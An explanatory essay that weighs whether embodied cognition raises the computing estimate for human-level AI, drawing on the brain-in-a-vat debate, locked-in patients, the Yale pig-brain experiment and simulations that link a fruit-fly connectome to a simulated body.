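Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think the body does part of a person's thinking. If they are right, a machine that thinks like a person has to do that part too, and a hardware estimate has to include the computing for it. If the body only supports the brain, as a cooling system supports a data centre, the machine needs substitutes for that support, such as electricity and coolant, but little or no extra computing.

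Both sides agree that the body affects thinking. For example, a person who faints stops thinking because too little blood reaches the brain. The two sides disagree about whether the body is also part of thinking. Supporters of embodied cognitive science believe it is, according to a review of Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's book *Evolving Enactivism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

### The brain in a vat

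In a well-known thought experiment, scientists remove a brain from its skull, keep it alive in a vat, and have a computer send it the signals that its nerves would have carried. If the brain would go on having the same experiences, the body isn't essential to them, which supports leaving it out of the estimate. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) conclude that a vat able to do this would have to be a body itself, so the thought experiment doesn't show that a brain can do without one.

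The argument starts with what it takes to keep a brain alive in a vat. The vat needs a protective casing, a fluid that carries away waste, and a blood substitute that delivers oxygen, glucose and many other substances. Active parts of the brain need more blood than resting ones, so the vat's vessels have to adjust the flow in response to the cells around them, as real blood vessels do.

The brain's needs depend largely on activity it generates itself, so an outside operator could not plan the supply in advance. The vat must react to the brain from moment to moment, and the brain must regulate the vat, much as it regulates the heart and hormones. Thompson and Cosmelli draw here on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who thinks the feeling of being a self comes from the brain's constant monitoring of the body it regulates.

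The vat also has to replace the senses. Whenever the brain commands the eyes to move, the signals in every fibre of the optic nerve have to change to match. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that even the fastest computer could not calculate these signals, and that nobody could store them in advance because there are too many possible combinations. Thompson and Cosmelli infer that the best solution, and probably the only one, is to give the brain physical sensors and artificial limbs that it controls.

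By this point the vat maintains itself and explores its surroundings with its own senses and limbs. Thompson and Cosmelli call any such system a body, whatever it is made of. Carrying out the thought experiment, which was meant to remove the body, would therefore require building a new one.

The argument is about what makes a creature conscious at all. An AI might do a person's thinking without being conscious, in which case the argument would not apply to it. The argument also doesn't show how much computing the substitute body would have to do. For example, a pump that speeds up when the brain needs more oxygen has to respond to the brain, but a very simple computer can control it.

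### The wider case for including the body

Gallagher's *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition* groups the theories in this field as the "4Es": embodied, embedded, extended and enactive. Roughly, they hold that thinking depends on the body, relies on the thinker's surroundings, can include tools such as notebooks, and consists partly of acting on the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* gives examples that motivated this work. People gesture when they talk, and gesturing helps them process language as well as communicate. Some visual processing is also more closely tied to bodily movement than researchers expected.

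The argument that matters most for hardware comes from Stapleton's *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, which argues that an artificial system that thinks as people do would need an internal body, and that having one allows organisms to evolve solutions that take far less computation. Engineers have built jointed legs that walk down a gentle slope with no motor or computer, because the legs' shape and weight produce the motion that a controller would otherwise have to calculate. If bodies reduce the computation the brain has to do in this way, a machine without a body might need more computing than the brain does. But the clearest examples involve movement, and it is much less obvious what computation a body saves someone proving a theorem.

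The body also has neurons outside the brain, about 200 million in the spinal cord and between 100 and 600 million in the gut. The spinal cord produces reflexes and helps to generate the rhythm of walking, and the gut can move food along without instructions from the brain. But together these neurons make up only 0.3 to 0.9% of a person's total. If the computing needed is proportional to the number of neurons, including them would raise an estimate by less than 1%, which is negligible when counts of the brain's own neurons differ by a factor of 1.6.

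Thompson and Cosmelli suggest that hormones and immune cells may be part of the system that produces consciousness, so their case does not depend on these neurons. They also mention glia, the brain's supporting cells, which they say outnumber neurons nine to one. Later counts put the ratio close to one to one. Glia are inside the skull, so a brain-only estimate would also have to include them if they take part in thinking.

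### The case for the brain alone

The philosopher Ned Block, whose view Thompson and Cosmelli set out to refute, distinguishes what causes an experience from what constitutes it. He argues that the body causes experiences by affecting the brain, and that if the same brain state came about in some other way, the experience would be the same.

Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, adds that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity matches experience in content and timing. Damage to the part of the brain that represents a limb can remove feeling from the limb, and people who have lost a limb can still feel pain in it. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that such evidence explains why a conscious person has one experience rather than another, but not why the person is conscious at all. They say the parts of the brain most involved in being conscious at all are closely tied to regulating the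 body.

Andy Clark argues that if experience depends on groups of neurons firing together to within a millisecond, the rest of the body may be too slow to take part. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that light passes through the eye in a fraction of the time that neurons take to process it. This is a good reply for the eye's lens but not for muscles, which take tens of milliseconds to produce a movement.

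Thompson and Cosmelli accept that the state of the brain might determine experience, even if scientists cannot explain experience without the brain's bodily context. This is a large concession for a hardware estimate, because if brain states do determine experience, a machine that reproduced them would be enough, as long as something supplied it with suitable inputs.

Patients who have lost most control of their bodies provide more direct evidence. A complete break of the spinal cord high in the neck removes movement and feeling below the injury, and the patient usually needs a ventilator to breathe. The actor Christopher Reeve broke his neck in 1995 and later directed films and wrote books. Problems with memory and attention are more common after spinal injuries than in the general population, but head injuries from the same accident, poor sleep and medication could explain many of them.

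In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem, often from a stroke, stops nearly all commands from reaching the muscles, but the patient stays awake and can usually move the eyes. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid while an assistant recited the alphabet. In 2008 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues gave ten locked-in patients mental tests that they could answer with their eyes, and concluded that such patients can recover essentially intact mental abilities. Those who did worse tended to have damage elsewhere in the brain.

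These cases show that people can think well without moving and with little feeling from most of the body, but not that a brain can think without a body. The patients' hearts, lungs and guts still send signals to the brain, many of them along the vagus nerve, which joins the brain above the spinal cord and so survives a broken neck. Hormones still reach the brain through the blood, and many locked-in patients can still feel touch. All these patients had also learned to think before they were injured, when their bodies worked.

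A 2019 experiment at Yale University went further in separating brains from bodies. Nenad Sestan's team took 32 brains from pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after death, the researchers connected the brains to a system of pumps, filters and heaters that circulated a blood substitute for six hours. Small blood vessels worked again and responded to drugs. Cells used oxygen and glucose, and neurons in slices of the tissue could still fire when stimulated.

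The treatment did not restore the coordinated electrical activity that accompanies consciousness. The blood substitute contained drugs that suppress the firing of neurons, so the experiment did not test whether that activity could have returned without them. The experiment showed that machines can, for several hours, do some of the work that the heart, lungs and kidneys do for brain cells. It could not test Thompson and Cosmelli's later steps, because a brain without coordinated activity does not regulate anything or use any senses.

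### What a simulated body would cost

An emulated brain would need signals from a body, whether or not the body is part of its mind. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap considers two standards for a simulated body. An adequate body gives the emulation enough of the right signals to function and act, while a convincing one feels almost the same as the original body.

For the surroundings, the roadmap cites Michael McGuigan's 2006 estimate that drawing scenes that look real and respond to the viewer, at 30 images per second, would take 518 to 1,037 trillion FLOP/s, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. This would add at most about 0.1% to the roadmap's figure of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for simulating the brain as a spiking network, and about a ten-millionth to its figure of 10²² for a model with electrical detail. But it is about as much as the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the whole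 brain.

Vision could need much less hardware. Games already produce fairly realistic scenes on one graphics card, whereas McGuigan's figure is equivalent to 6 to 12 RTX 4090s. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, so a program could draw the rest in less detail. An AI with a robot body would not need to compute its surroundings, since its cameras would record the real ones.

The estimate would rise much more if thinking depended on events throughout the body at the same level of detail as in the brain. The body weighs about 50 times as much as the brain, so simulating all of it with the same computing per kilogram would multiply the estimate by about 50. Even this extreme version of the embodied view would add less than two orders of magnitude, whereas Carlsmith's range for the brain alone spans four.

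### A fruit fly's brain in a simulated body

Researchers have tried connecting a simulated brain to a simulated body in the fruit fly, whose wiring they have mapped. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map of the fly's brain into an integrate-and-fire model of about 140,000 neurons. The strength of each connection is

w = ± n × 0.275 millivolts

where n is the number of synapses from one neuron to the other. The sign depends on which chemical the sending neuron is predicted to release, and determines whether it excites or inhibits the other. About 160 synapses activated at once can make a resting neuron fire. The 0.275 millivolts was the only value that the team tuned, so that sugar would activate the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. The model went on to predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

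In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, showed this model controlling a simulated fly that walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the team combined existing models of the brain, the visual system and the body.

| Part | Taken from data | Added by people |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Connections, synapse counts and predicted transmitters | The same simple equation for every neuron |
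| Body | Shape, from an X-ray scan of a fly | Simulated joints, forces and contacts |
| Senses | Which neurons respond to sugar or touch | How strongly each stimulus activates them |
| Brain's commands | Which neurons are involved in turning, walking, grooming and feeding | How their firing rates change speed and direction |
| Leg movements | The walking of real flies | Controllers trained to imitate it |

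The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which Eon says may be too slow for some behaviours. The visual system is connected but has little effect on what the fly does. The model also has no learning, hunger or hormones. Eon calls the work a research and demonstration platform, not proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's behaviour.

Critics doubted that the fly's wiring explained much of what the video showed. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton's team connected the nervous system of a roundworm, with about 300 neurons, to a simulated fly body. The team used deep reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to convert the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Realistic walking is therefore weak evidence that the brain is the right one when the link between brain and body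 has been trained. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts of its simulation, but Eon says the links were chosen by hand and the controllers were trained by imitation.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used a newer map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They joined its 172,433 neurons to the body with fixed rules instead of training the link. The simulated fly reached 95% of the sources of a smell, but only 18% when they shuffled the connections. It reached 2% when they replayed the same leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, without letting the fly respond to its senses.

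Later work showed that the steering came from one of the hand-written rules. This rule compares the smell on the two sides of the head and slows the legs on the side where the smell is stronger. The brain model supplies only a number that determines whether the fly turns towards the smell or away, and how sharply. Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the system in *The cyborg fly*, and the fly reached 22.8 of 32 sources on average. With the rule switched off, it reached 1.9, no better than wandering at random. With the rule on and the brain's number fixed at 1, a shuffled brain did as well as the intact one. Minnick and colleagues had noted that their tests did not show that the wiring computes the turn.

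Muñoz Arias also tested what two complete maps, from a female and a male fly, could do without added controllers. Both extended the proboscis in response to sugar and resisted a push on a leg, but neither could hold the body up, walk on six legs or fly steadily. The brain could steer in flight, but the body stayed in the air only because of a controller trained for *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, a separate fly model.

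The coordination may be missing because the maps leave out details of the nervous system, such as the true strengths of synapses and electrical connections between neurons. The simulated body could also be the cause. In free flight, its rotation halves within about half a wingbeat, compared with about two wingbeats in a real fly, so even a perfect copy of a fly's nervous system might fail to control it. This supports the embodied view's claim that brains and bodies are closely matched, but it doesn't show that the body takes much computing.

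### How the fly's body and brain compare

Eon has not published how much computing its demonstration used, but other teams have timed similar brain models and the same kind of body. The table gives the slowdowns they measured.

| What the computer simulates | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, about 140,000 neurons | Ordinary processor | 4.4 to 14 |
| Brain, about 140,000 neurons | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.05 to 5.8 |
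| Brain and nerve cord, 166,700 neurons | 1 programmable chip | 0.87 |
| One body | Ordinary processor | about 0.5 |
| 1,000 bodies at once | 1 RTX 3080 Ti graphics card | 83 |

The first two rows come from *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025). Intel designed the Loihi 2 chip for spiking networks, and it runs fastest when few neurons fire. The third row is the average from tests in *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026), which simulated a fly's entire central nervous system on one low-cost field-programmable gate array. Under sustained heavy input, the simulation ran slightly slower than real time.

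*Simulating embodied sensorimotor control with NeuroMechFly v2* gives the figure for one body. The paper covers FlyGym, the software behind the body that Eon used. The figure implies that the brain takes roughly 9 to 28 times as long to simulate as the body on ordinary processors. The ratio is rough because the tests used different processors. On Loihi 2 chips, the simulated brain can run faster than the simulated body.

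More realistic muscles would also narrow the speed gap between the body and brain simulations. When Muñoz Arias replaced the standard leg controls with simulated muscles and motors, the physics simulation needed time steps of 0.01 milliseconds, a tenth of the usual length. If each step took as long to compute as before, the body simulation would run at about a fifth of real-time speed, similar to the brain simulation.

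The body should take a much smaller share of the computing for a human than for a fly, because a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, but a human body does not have 600,000 times as many joints. If a human body took 1,000 times as much computing as a fly's, and a human brain 600,000 times as much, the body would add about 0.01% to 0.02% to the brain's computing, or up to 0.2% with the shorter steps. These estimates cover only movement and contact with the surroundings, not hormones, digestion or the immune system.

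### Language models and borrowed experience

Language models such as Kimi K3 have no real or simulated body, so the hardware estimate for tasks they do as well as a person doesn't have to include any hardware for a body.

A supporter of embodied cognition can reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies. Someone who has never touched a hot pan can learn from other people's descriptions that it burns. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities that have little to do with the senses, less close on sensory qualities, and least close on those involving movement. This suggests that people can convey much of their bodily experience through text, but not all of it.

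Stapleton's claim is about systems that think the way people do, so it could be true even if language models did all the same tasks by other means. But the writers' bodies contributed to the training text before the model was trained, and how the writers gained their knowledge doesn't change the hardware needed to run the finished model.

An AI may need more than text to learn a new physical skill. Its developers can let it practise with a robot or in many simulated bodies at once. In FlyGym's *GPU-accelerated simulation using MuJoCo Warp*, one graphics card ran 1,000 simulated flies. Each moved about 83 times slower than a real fly, but together they produced 12 seconds of practice for each second of real time. Most of this computing would be needed only for training, because the AI could then use the skill in a real robot without simulating a body.
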